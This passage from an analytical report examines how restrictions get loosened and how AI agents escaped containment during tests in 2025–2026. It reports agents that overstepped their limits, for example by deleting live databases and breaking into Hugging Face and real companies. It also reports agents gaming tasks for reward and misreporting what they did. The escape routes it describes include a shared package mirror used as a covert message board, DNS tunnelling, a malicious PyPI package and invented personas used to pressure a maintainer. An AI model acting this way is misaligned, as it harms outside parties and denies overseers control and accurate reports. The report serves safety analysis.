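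Business Insider found more evidence about motive in internal emails and interviews with seven current and former employees. In November 2017, Uber's product team set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a demonstration at the end of the year. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. Their stated reason was that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers, and they wrote that the operator should take over instead. Employees also described pressure to impress the company's new chief executive with a smooth ride. A few weeks later, the engineers restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

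The timing suggests that the demonstration mattered, but an engineer worried only about false alarms would have made the same change. In either case, people removed a protection because it interfered with a working test, and the record shows who removed it, what was going wrong and what a narrower fix would have looked like. This case is the best evidence here for debugging pressure. It differs from a hurried repair to a sandbox because Uber and Volvo designed the shutdown of the factory systems together, and the NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action could be technically reasonable.

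The engineers were also relying on the operator just after Uber had weakened that protection. In September and October 2017, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. One engineer told Business Insider that teams did not always know when another team had disabled a feature. This closely fits Rasmussen's account of separate decisions that erode each other's defences.

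### GitLab's deleted database

GitLab.com kept its data on a primary database server. A secondary server copied every change so it could take over if the primary failed. On 31 January 2017, a surge in load broke the copying. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes the repair almost step by step.

To rebuild the secondary, engineers had to empty its data directory and run a copying tool. The tool hung without a useful message. After several attempts, it reported that the primary allowed too few connections for copying, so they raised that limit from 3 to 32. The database then failed to restart because a different setting, the total number of connections, was 8,000. This was far too high, though it had caused no trouble for almost a year. They cut it to 2,000 and the database restarted, but the copying tool still hung.

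One engineer suspected that the earlier attempts had left files behind and decided to empty the secondary's directory again, but ran the command on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped it within a second or two. By then, only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes remained, according to GitLab's first account. A colleague later explained that the tool normally prints nothing while it waits for the primary to start sending data, so the lack of output that prompted the deletion had not been a sign of leftover files.

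GitLab's daily backups had been failing because of a version mismatch, and the mail system had rejected the warning emails. GitLab recovered most of its data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier for a load test. The site was down for about 18 hours, and GitLab estimated that the data loss affected 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

None of the settings that the engineers changed caused the loss. They already had permission to delete data on both servers, whose names differed by a single digit, and nothing made the primary harder to erase than the secondary. The incident is therefore a poor example of debugging pressure, even though it happened during a difficult debugging session. It does show how an uninformative failure leads people to try increasingly drastic repairs, as it led the administrators whom Xu and colleagues studied.

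Afterwards, GitLab planned to make it more obvious which server an engineer was using, but decided against blocking dangerous commands. It argued that blocking one command would leave many other ways to lose data, and that engineers should be able to make mistakes and recover quickly. This approach is sensible when the possible damage is to a company's own data and the backups work, but much less useful when a mistake harms someone outside the company.

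### Replit's agent and the live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the app's live database.

The freeze was only an instruction. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit then used the same database for previews, testing and live operation, so an agent that could edit test data could also delete live data. The app was a demonstration, but it held real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

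Press accounts do not establish what, if anything, the agent was trying to fix. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, it answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. Language models can give plausible explanations of their behaviour that have little to do with its causes, and this agent was wrong about a simpler matter when it told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025).

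Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion should never be possible, and promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically. It also worked on a planning mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without it making any.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. However, when a user publishes an app, Replit applies any changes in the development database's structure to the live one, including deleted tables and columns. A user who publishes without checking these changes could presumably still lose live data. Separating the two databases completely would be safer, but it would also prevent people from updating their apps.

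No account of the incident describes anyone loosening a restriction. Replit had given the agent access to live data by design, perhaps because a single database is simpler for beginners. The case is better evidence that a spoken or written rule is a weak substitute for a technical restriction, particularly when the system that must follow the rule can also break it.

### Amazon's Kiro agent

Amazon and the Financial Times agree that a December 2025 interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. They disagree about how large the interruption was and whether AI was to blame.

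The newspaper reported that engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the system's environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption. The newspaper also reported, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, that the company's AI tools had the permissions of a human operator and that nobody had to review their changes. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes a source who said that the engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention" and called the outages small but entirely foreseeable.

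Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing commands. The event affected only one of 39 regions of Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it, but still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

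The newspaper described a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It also said that the second incident had not affected any AWS service used by customers, so the dispute may be partly about what counts as an outage.

The two accounts of the December event are more compatible than Amazon's rebuttal suggests. Amazon is right that the access controls failed. If an engineer has too much access and hands a task to an agent, the agent can use all of it. The choice of tool may also have mattered, because a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment but might have hesitated, or asked a colleague, before doing something so drastic to fix an ordinary problem.

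Debugging pressure may have contributed in two ways, but the evidence for both is thin. If the Financial Times's source is right, the engineers gave up step-by-step supervision to get a problem fixed. The role's excess permissions might also have come from an old repair, but they could equally have come from a mistake in its original setup. Amazon has not published its internal report, which may settle this.

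### The case for testing on live systems

Despite cases like these, many experienced engineers argue for testing in production, which means testing on systems that real users or third parties depend on. Their reason is that some faults appear nowhere else.

The usual alternative is a staging environment, a private copy of the live system. In *Testing in Production, the safe way* (2018), the engineer Cindy Sridharan argues that such copies are rarely close enough to the original. A staging environment usually has fewer machines and connections, and its databases and traffic-handling equipment are often set up differently. If a database shares a machine with the application that uses it, no network fault can occur between them. Engineers also restart staging systems frequently, so a slow memory leak that would crash a live server after a month may go unnoticed. Privacy law may prevent them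 from copying real users' data. A speaker in a talk published by IT Revolution pointed out that the low traffic in staging may never set off some alarms.

Majors (2019), in *Test in production*, goes further and argues that engineers who spend their days on copies, which they can safely destroy, learn bad habits such as taking shortcuts and running "terrifying commands". GitLab's engineer made a related mistake, because emptying the directory would have been harmless on the intended server. But the engineer was working on live servers at the time, so the case does not show that more practice in production would have helped. Majors worked for Honeycomb, which sells software for observing live systems, and so had a commercial interest in the argument.

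Advocates of testing in production set demanding conditions for it. In a passage quoted by Soric, Sridharan says that doing it safely requires extensive automation, a firm grasp of best practice, and systems designed for it from the start. Increment's *I test in prod* holds that all engineers already test in production, and that the danger comes from refusing to admit it and therefore not investing in tools and training. Majors's methods include gradual rollout, which exposes only a few users to a change at first. Sridharan thinks many organisations rely too heavily on staging, though she does not consider it useless.

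None of the five cases met these conditions. Sendmail's debugging option was a useful tool for testing in production, but anyone on the internet could use it. Replit's users were testing in production, perhaps without knowing it. Uber needed public roads to find out how its cars behaved among real pedestrians. But its employees told Business Insider that its simulations were almost nonexistent and its track tests disorganised, so it was probably using the roads to find faults it could have found elsewhere.

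The argument for testing in production is strongest for faults that engineers can reverse. If a new version of a website crashes for 1% of its users, engineers can restore the old version within minutes. Gradual rollout gives much less protection against an action that does all its damage at once, such as deleting the only copy of a database. It also doesn't obtain the consent of outsiders. People who use a website have at least chosen to deal with its operator, whereas Herzberg had no dealings with Uber.

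### Loosened tests that went well

These five incidents became public for different reasons. The worm disrupted thousands of machines, so nobody could have hidden it. A federal agency had a legal duty to investigate Herzberg's death. GitLab chose to publish its mistakes and streamed the recovery on YouTube. Lemkin posted about the Replit deletion as it unfolded, and the Kiro account came from unnamed people who spoke to a newspaper. If Herzberg had crossed a few seconds earlier, nobody would have reported the disabled brakes.

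Case reports cannot show how dangerous it is to loosen a restriction, because teams that do so without harm rarely record it. The Uber investigation is unusual because it gives some idea of how many tests were uneventful. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. But Uber changed its software and braking settings over that period, so the trips did not all test the same configuration.

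A long run of safe trips can be less reassuring than it sounds. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. After 50,000 trips without a death, the risk could still have been as high as about one in 16,700 per trip. A team that makes hundreds of trips a week could easily mistake such a record for proof of safety, just as NASA's engineers grew used to damaged O-rings.

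Reports also leave out harm that a loosened restriction prevented. Uber's engineers feared that sudden braking would endanger other drivers, and this fear had some basis. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed hard braking, or how many more there would have been without the one-second delay.

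The record of an incident can also change afterward. Fortune (2026) describes internal Amazon documents, prepared for a meeting about a series of later outages, that originally listed generative AI-assisted changes as a factor. According to CNBC, someone deleted that reference before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. The deletion may have corrected an error, but a researcher who had only the final version would not know that anyone had suspected AI.

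## OpenAI's research environment in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their sandboxes and broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own tests until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. In August OpenAI published a technical report that lists most of the company's decisions about access in chronological order.

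No published account describes an engineer widening access to fix a failing run. The incident is still useful for studying debugging pressure because restrictions were making tasks fail and staff repeatedly had to decide whether to stop the tests.

### What the agents could reach

The agents had no direct internet connection, but many needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use its package mirror, Artifactory, which was connected to the internet.

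Many workloads shared one login for the mirror by design. OpenAI describes it as a reader's login, but agents used it, without exploiting any flaw, to leave files that other agents would find. The mirror became an improvised message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

Some workloads could also read web pages through a cache, a service that fetched pages under central rules. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) describes another setup, in which agents were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. Starting in May, the agents found they could post on a German programming wiki, and they kept posting after its administrator began deleting their pages.

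OpenAI granted the mirror, the login and the cache on purpose, so they count as access by design. The record contains no evidence that an engineer originally chose a shared login because separate ones kept failing, though this is possible. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from "the combination of several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks". This closely resembles Rasmussen's account of drift, but OpenAI was commenting on live systems in general, not reporting a finding about this one.

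### Tasks that nobody could solve

The spreadsheet task of 8 May was part of a training run. It linked to online files that the agent could not open, and the agent used the mirror because it was one of the few tools available. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its task and left a note on the mirror asking other agents to upload it.

The next day, an agent in the same experiment needed the same file. Unlike the run of 8 May, this experiment had web access through the cache, but the agent searched and could not find the file. It then tried to get the file from Hugging Face, using a credential that one of the site's users had exposed online. Web access had not fixed the task, and it had given the agent a way to misuse a stranger's account. Putting the file in the sandbox or dropping the task would have fixed the problem. OpenAI does not explain why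 only one of the experiments had web access, so the difference is not evidence that somebody allowed web access because tasks were failing.

OpenAI says it tries to correct faulty training tasks, but that unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the scale of training make it hard to catch them all. These faults mattered because the models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. In one task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site that had no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had full administrative control of the machine, used that to change the time, and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. A restriction that blocks a task can therefore weaken containment even if no engineer loosens it, because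 the model learns to look for a way round it.

The July tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of text called a flag. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved ((93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700)).

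In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that 30–40% of the benchmark's programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. The share that no model had solved was lower, at 22%, perhaps because OpenAI's scoring program accepted a flag however the agent had obtained it. The sandbox did not make these tasks so hard, and opening the network would have helped with them only by letting agents cheat.

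An engineer reading a list of failed runs would have trouble telling whether a task needed a missing file, was impossible, or was just very difficult, because in each case the agent works for a long time and returns nothing useful. Internet access might raise the score in all three cases, and the engineer could easily take the higher score as proof that the lack of access had caused the failures.

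### Warnings in May and June

By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the mirror. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the mirror. The next day, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network and raised an alert. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation and recognised that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice.

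The agents kept control of the mirror for another week, until their heavy use of it caused an outage late on 4 July. The outage led engineers to examine the mirror closely, and they took it offline on 5 July. Shen and colleagues' observation about permissions seems to apply here too, since people responded more forcefully when the service stopped working than when it worked but agents were misusing it. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the staff on call in June, because the July responders had also found unauthorised accounts and altered settings, which were much clearer signs of a break-in.

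### The repairs and the restart

| Date | OpenAI's decision | Effect on the agents' access |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the evaluation continue | None |
| 5 July | Take the mirror offline and revoke the agents' credentials | No packages from that mirror |
| 6 July | Start a rebuilt mirror without the shared login | Packages again, with fewer types of request allowed |
| 7 July | Restart the hacking evaluations | Access to the rebuilt mirror |
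| 20 July | Block ExploitGym and, at first, all outbound connections | No network access |

The rebuilt mirror was running about five and a half hours after responders opened a security incident. The repair narrowed access by removing the shared login from new workloads and blocking the route agents had used to become administrators. A quick repair made under debugging pressure would be expected to leave access wider than before.

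The new mirror still had to fetch packages from outside. On 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Just after midnight on 8 July, the day after the evaluations restarted, agents reached a public website. They then exploited a flaw in the mirror that nobody at OpenAI knew about, so the responders could not have fixed it in advance. But they could still have asked whether a service that agents had just taken over should keep its internet connection, or whether hacking tests needed the service at all.

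The rebuild also erased the message board, and agents created a new one on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues explain that the mirror was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could leave messages with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Removing the shared login could not prevent this. It also could not undo the training of the internal research model behind most of the activity, because that model had been trained while the earlier board and internet route were available.

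After OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, it removed the mirror from the research environment, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model. It then brought workloads back one at a time under stricter network rules.

### Why the tests continued

OpenAI's main explanation is that it misjudged the severity of what it saw. In its August summary, OpenAI wrote that when it restarted the tests, it had not yet understood what the message board and the internet access meant for containment, and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It also acknowledged weaknesses in how staff escalated warnings.

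The internal team in late May and the responders on 27 June had both noticed the message board, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know that it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI says that misbehaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security team might repair a compromised server without asking why the model had attacked it.

There is less evidence of pressure to keep the tests running. OpenAI evaluates models before releasing them, so a halt could delay a release. It restarted the hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a shared service, which was fast given that it did not yet understand what the agents had been doing. But no published message or interview mentions a deadline, and the advice of 27 June was that stopping was unnecessary, with no suggestion that it would be too disruptive.

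OpenAI's later conduct fits both explanations. It accepted long delays once it knew about Hugging Face, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Perhaps its staff would have stopped the tests in June if they had understood the danger. Or the company may have become willing to accept a halt only when there was an outside victim.

Misjudgment and pressure can also work together, since people who need a result may demand stronger evidence before they stop a test. Records of other alerts could help distinguish the two. Pressure would be the better explanation if on-call staff readily stopped runs whose results nobody was waiting for but let urgent runs continue after similar alerts. If they let both kinds continue, misjudgment would be enough to explain their decisions.

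The evidence so far directly supports misjudged severity as a cause, and pressure is a plausible additional one. Any such pressure would not have been debugging pressure in the strict sense, because the staff declined to impose a new restriction rather than removing an existing one to clear an error.

### The independent assessment

The assessment by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt was a joint effort by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, roughly 1,200 used the board and 700 joined the attack. About 95% of those involved ran the internal model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI says also took unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests.

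Wijk and colleagues agree that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, but they describe the motive for the attack differently from OpenAI, which in its technical report emphasises the search for solutions online. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that the scoring program would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI confirms in its summary that its version made no such check and says that the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

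This difference matters for anyone deciding what to restrict. If the agents had wanted only the answers, OpenAI could have removed much of the incentive by keeping the answers off the internet. An incentive that came from the agents' mistaken beliefs about the scoring program would have been harder to remove, although OpenAI could have told them plainly how it would score the task and given them a way to report that the task was impossible.

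The assessment cannot establish why OpenAI let the tests continue. Its scope, which the investigators agreed with OpenAI, excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and of the company's own investigation. OpenAI chose the period to be assessed. That period began on 26 June, after the warnings in May, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so OpenAI is the only source for the public account of the advice on 27 June.

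The investigators disclosed other limits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text, though they state that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Because the records were long, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and could not rule out that a model involved in the attack had misled them about it. However, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps, which makes a deliberate attempt to restrict their findings less likely.

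Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI later dismissed three employees who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter on 8 October, the three denied mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

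The allegation concerns how the three handled information, so it does not bear directly on what METR and Redwood Research found. The letter's other claim, that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to, is more relevant to containment. If this is true, staff may be less likely to pass on an observation like the one in late May, which already failed to reach the people who needed it.

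### The gap in name lookup

On 20 September 2026, an agent in another OpenAI training run gained limited internet access. Its task was to identify a person from biographical clues, using an offline copy of the web. The sandbox could also use the Domain Name System (DNS), which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. According to CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*, DNS could still reach the live internet. After its searches failed and the sandbox blocked its direct connections, the agent found that it could use DNS to exchange short messages with an outside chatbot.

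It tested the connection with a question about the capital of France and then sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and the other four were about ways to search or reach the web. It never identified the person.

Like the package mirror, the lookup service had wider access than the sandboxes, which OpenAI allowed to use it for an ordinary purpose. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes a gap in the filtering of lookups, which suggests that access was left open by mistake and the agent then exploited it. The available accounts do not mention an engineer loosening the filter after a failure. Loosening it would be tempting, though, because almost any program that uses the network produces connection errors when its sandbox cannot look up names.

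OpenAI's monitoring worked much better than it had in the summer. CircleID reports that the first outside reply arrived at 9:50 and that the system raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02. A person acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run continued until 12:34. An automatic shutdown had failed, and staff were unsure whether to stop the run. A later review found other cases of outside access through name lookup that had not triggered alerts of the expected severity.

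In August, OpenAI had introduced a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert was false. If the rule covered this run, as the alert's priority suggests, they should have paused it by about 10:35, two hours before they did. The rule was meant to settle in advance whether to pause, a question the on-call staff had faced on 27 June, but people were still unsure when the alert came.

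OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe to run, had also relied partly on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. When that assumption proved false, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models used tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It did this even though the agent had only questioned a chatbot. In July, OpenAI had restarted hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over its mirror. The company was evidently more willing to stop work by September, so the delay on the day looks more like confusion about the rule than reluctance to lose a training run.

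## Tests run by outside evaluators in 2026

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw in a package mirror before they could attack Hugging Face. In the tests that outside evaluators ran the same year, agents already had the access they misused. These evaluators often test models with the usual safeguards turned off, and they work for competing companies, so one weak setup can affect several companies.

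| Evaluator | What the agents could reach | How they came to have the access |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | The open internet | AISI granted it so that they could download tools |
| Irregular, from January | The open internet | A misconfiguration left it open |
| Frontier Security, reported in August | GitHub and some package sites | An allowlist for package maintenance included GitHub |
| AISI, November | Protected parts of a simulated network | A router in the simulation had the wrong settings |

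None of the published accounts describes an engineer giving agents more access to fix a failing run.

### Internet access for downloading tools

In late July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that agents try to break into. It gave the agents internet access to download tools and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI reported that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of the 122 runs.

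In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. A member of the public ran the code, but in an isolated environment. The agent had also sent traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. This set off a security alert on 28 July, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

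All the models had internet access, but Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Agents that were supposed to work separately could therefore help one another through the internet, much as OpenAI's agents did through the package mirror.

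A proxy like the one in METR's Hawk would have let agents download many tools while blocking most of what Mythos 5 did on GitHub. Downloading a tool mostly requires fetching data, while opening accounts and submitting code require sending it. AISI says it already uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to build something similar for its cyber ranges. It left the ranges open because it wanted the agents to have what a human attacker would have.

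AISI admits that it was too slow to revisit a risk judgment it had made for earlier models. Network access stayed the same while the agents using it became more capable, so the risk grew without the increase in access that most accounts of permission creep assume. A log of changes to the network settings would have shown nothing unusual.

Errors in the test may have encouraged the agents to go beyond the intended scope. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed that it could solve the challenge no other way. But in other runs, agents left the scope even though they had the instructions they needed.

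OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off-limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Out-Law reports that AISI's technical report lists this omission among five possible contributing factors. A human tester would probably have understood that permission to attack three simulated networks did not extend to deceiving a stranger on GitHub. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed instructions about internet use.

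### The open connection at Irregular

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched for similar cases in 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The search began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents involving six runs. All three involved Irregular's test environments. Anthropic had told Claude that each environment was a simulation without internet access.

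In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 found setup instructions that named a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of these systems was a security company's scanner, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

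Opus 4.7 and the research model both turned to the internet after they had trouble reaching their simulated targets. OpenAI's agents had similarly looked for ways around tasks they could not solve.

Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The wider search found a fourth incident, unnoticed until August, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems in January.

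Other companies had the same problem. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website, again because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. Meta then confirmed that one of its models had also compromised an outside organisation during Irregular's tests. In The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, an Irregular spokesperson called the three companies' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether other clients were affected.

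Misuse was rare enough to go unnoticed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports it in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's first review found about one affected run in 23,500. Neither figure measures the risk of leaving a connection open, because the companies have not published how many runs were connected. If only 6,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were connected, for example, the rate among those would be one in 1,000.

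The internet connection would have been much easier to find than its misuse. An engineer who tried to open a public website from inside an affected environment would have found it in seconds. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests could have helped.

### Did the deadline matter?

Irregular says it runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. An engineer working under that pressure might open a network to get a failing test to work, but Irregular does not connect the deadline to the error.

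The published accounts describe a misconfiguration, a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic about internet access, and a fictional name that Irregular did not recognize as matching a real site. They do not give the date of the faulty setting, identify who was responsible for it, or mention a failed run that prompted someone to change it.

A hurried repair during a single job also doesn't fully explain the timing of the cases. Anthropic's earliest known case was in January, and the earliest of the three it first disclosed was in April. If the same setting caused them all, it stayed in place for months and probably through several rounds of testing.

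A short deadline may better explain why nobody caught the misuse. If a round of testing has 3,000 runs and a reviewer needs ten minutes to read each one, reading them all would take 500 hours, or three eight-hour days for about 21 people. Automated monitoring could reduce the work, but Irregular says most existing tools flag the hacking the models are supposed to do. This explanation is also an inference, because Irregular has not said how many transcripts its staff read or whether they wanted more time.

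Another possibility is that Irregular opened the network for tests that needed it and then reused the setting in tests that should have been offline. This is consistent with Irregular's account, in which the company says that internet access is sometimes necessary and promises to document each test's setup more clearly. Anthropic's statement that neither company knew about the misconfiguration rules out a deliberate decision to connect these tests, but the setting could still have carried over from earlier ones.

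Critics found Irregular's explanation evasive. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, argues in the article that Irregular offered three incompatible explanations for the matching name. The company had blamed human oversight, said the real site was not widely known, and noted that new sites can appear after testers choose a name.

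The first two explanations are compatible, because a reviewer can easily overlook an obscure site. The third seems not to apply, since Irregular says its initial review missed the connection, which implies that the site already existed. All three explain why models chose that target, but not why they could reach it. The PyPI attack and the scan of 9,000 targets did not depend on a matching name.

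Irregular also says the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different one. Irregular's statement could be right if it refers only to the matching name, but that would leave most of Anthropic's cases unexplained. Woodward complained that nothing in Irregular's account was "falsifiable by an outside reader". A dated history of the network settings would address much of this criticism and might also show whether anyone had changed the settings to fix a failure.

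### An allowlist that included the answers

Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity start-up, tested Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model that anyone can download, in a sandbox that blocked most of the web. According to Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, the sandbox had an allowlist meant for package maintenance, which included PyPI and other package sites but also GitHub. Kimi K3 found the benchmark's answers on GitHub and used them.

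It is reasonable to include GitHub on such a list because many programs download components from it. But GitHub also holds much unrelated material, and a filter that checks only a site's name cannot distinguish a needed component from a file of answers. Blocking uploads would have stopped many of the agents' actions in AISI's test, but it would not have helped here because Kimi K3 only had to read.

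This case is closer to debugging pressure than Irregular's is, because the allowlist existed to keep software installation working. It would be a clear example if someone added GitHub after a download failed, but it is unclear from the accounts how GitHub got onto the list, and it may have been there by default.

*Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Frontier Security blamed the escape on the model's lack of guardrails, while AISI blamed it on how Frontier Security had configured the test. Frontier Security said it had not intentionally enabled internet access. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* quotes a reply saying that users must configure the testing tool themselves and can consult detailed guidance.

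Both criticisms can be correct. A better-behaved model would have ignored the answers, but testers cannot rely on good behaviour they have not yet measured. AISI is right about configuration, although it had made a related mistake less than two weeks earlier, when it assumed that agents would use open internet access only to download tools.

### A head start in a simulated network

In November, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

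AISI meant for the agents to break into the network's outer machines before moving further in. Instead, a misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as internal traffic and reach protected services directly, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

This error was inside the simulation, so it made the test easier but did not give agents a route to real systems. It probably does not explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, presumably on a network with the same error. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. These figures are for the network AISI built, which was weaker than the one it designed.

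AISI also turned off a set of Windows protections because they did not work well with nested virtualization, in which one virtual machine runs inside another. Of the four cases, this comes closest to debugging pressure, because the testers turned off protections that interfered with the test. But the protections defended the simulated company's computers and did not contain the agents. AISI also disclosed the change, so readers can account for it when interpreting the results. Zorz does not say whether AISI looked for a way to keep some of the protections on.

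### Whether realistic tests need the internet

Irregular and AISI both defend internet access as a way to make hacking tests realistic. AISI wants to know what a capable attacker could do with a model, and real attackers use the internet. Irregular calls controlled access "at times critical for realistic evaluations". An overly restrictive test could make a dangerous model look safe, and a company might then release it with too few safeguards.

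For a similar reason, AISI turns off the filters that model developers use to block hacking. It wants to measure a model's underlying ability, and says both choices have been common practice in testing advanced models.

The case for turning off the filters is stronger than the case for allowing internet access, because internet access is easier to replace. Testers can store common tools in the sandbox or supply copies of useful websites. But an agent might think of an obscure tool that the testers did not include, and its failure would then partly reflect their lack of foresight.

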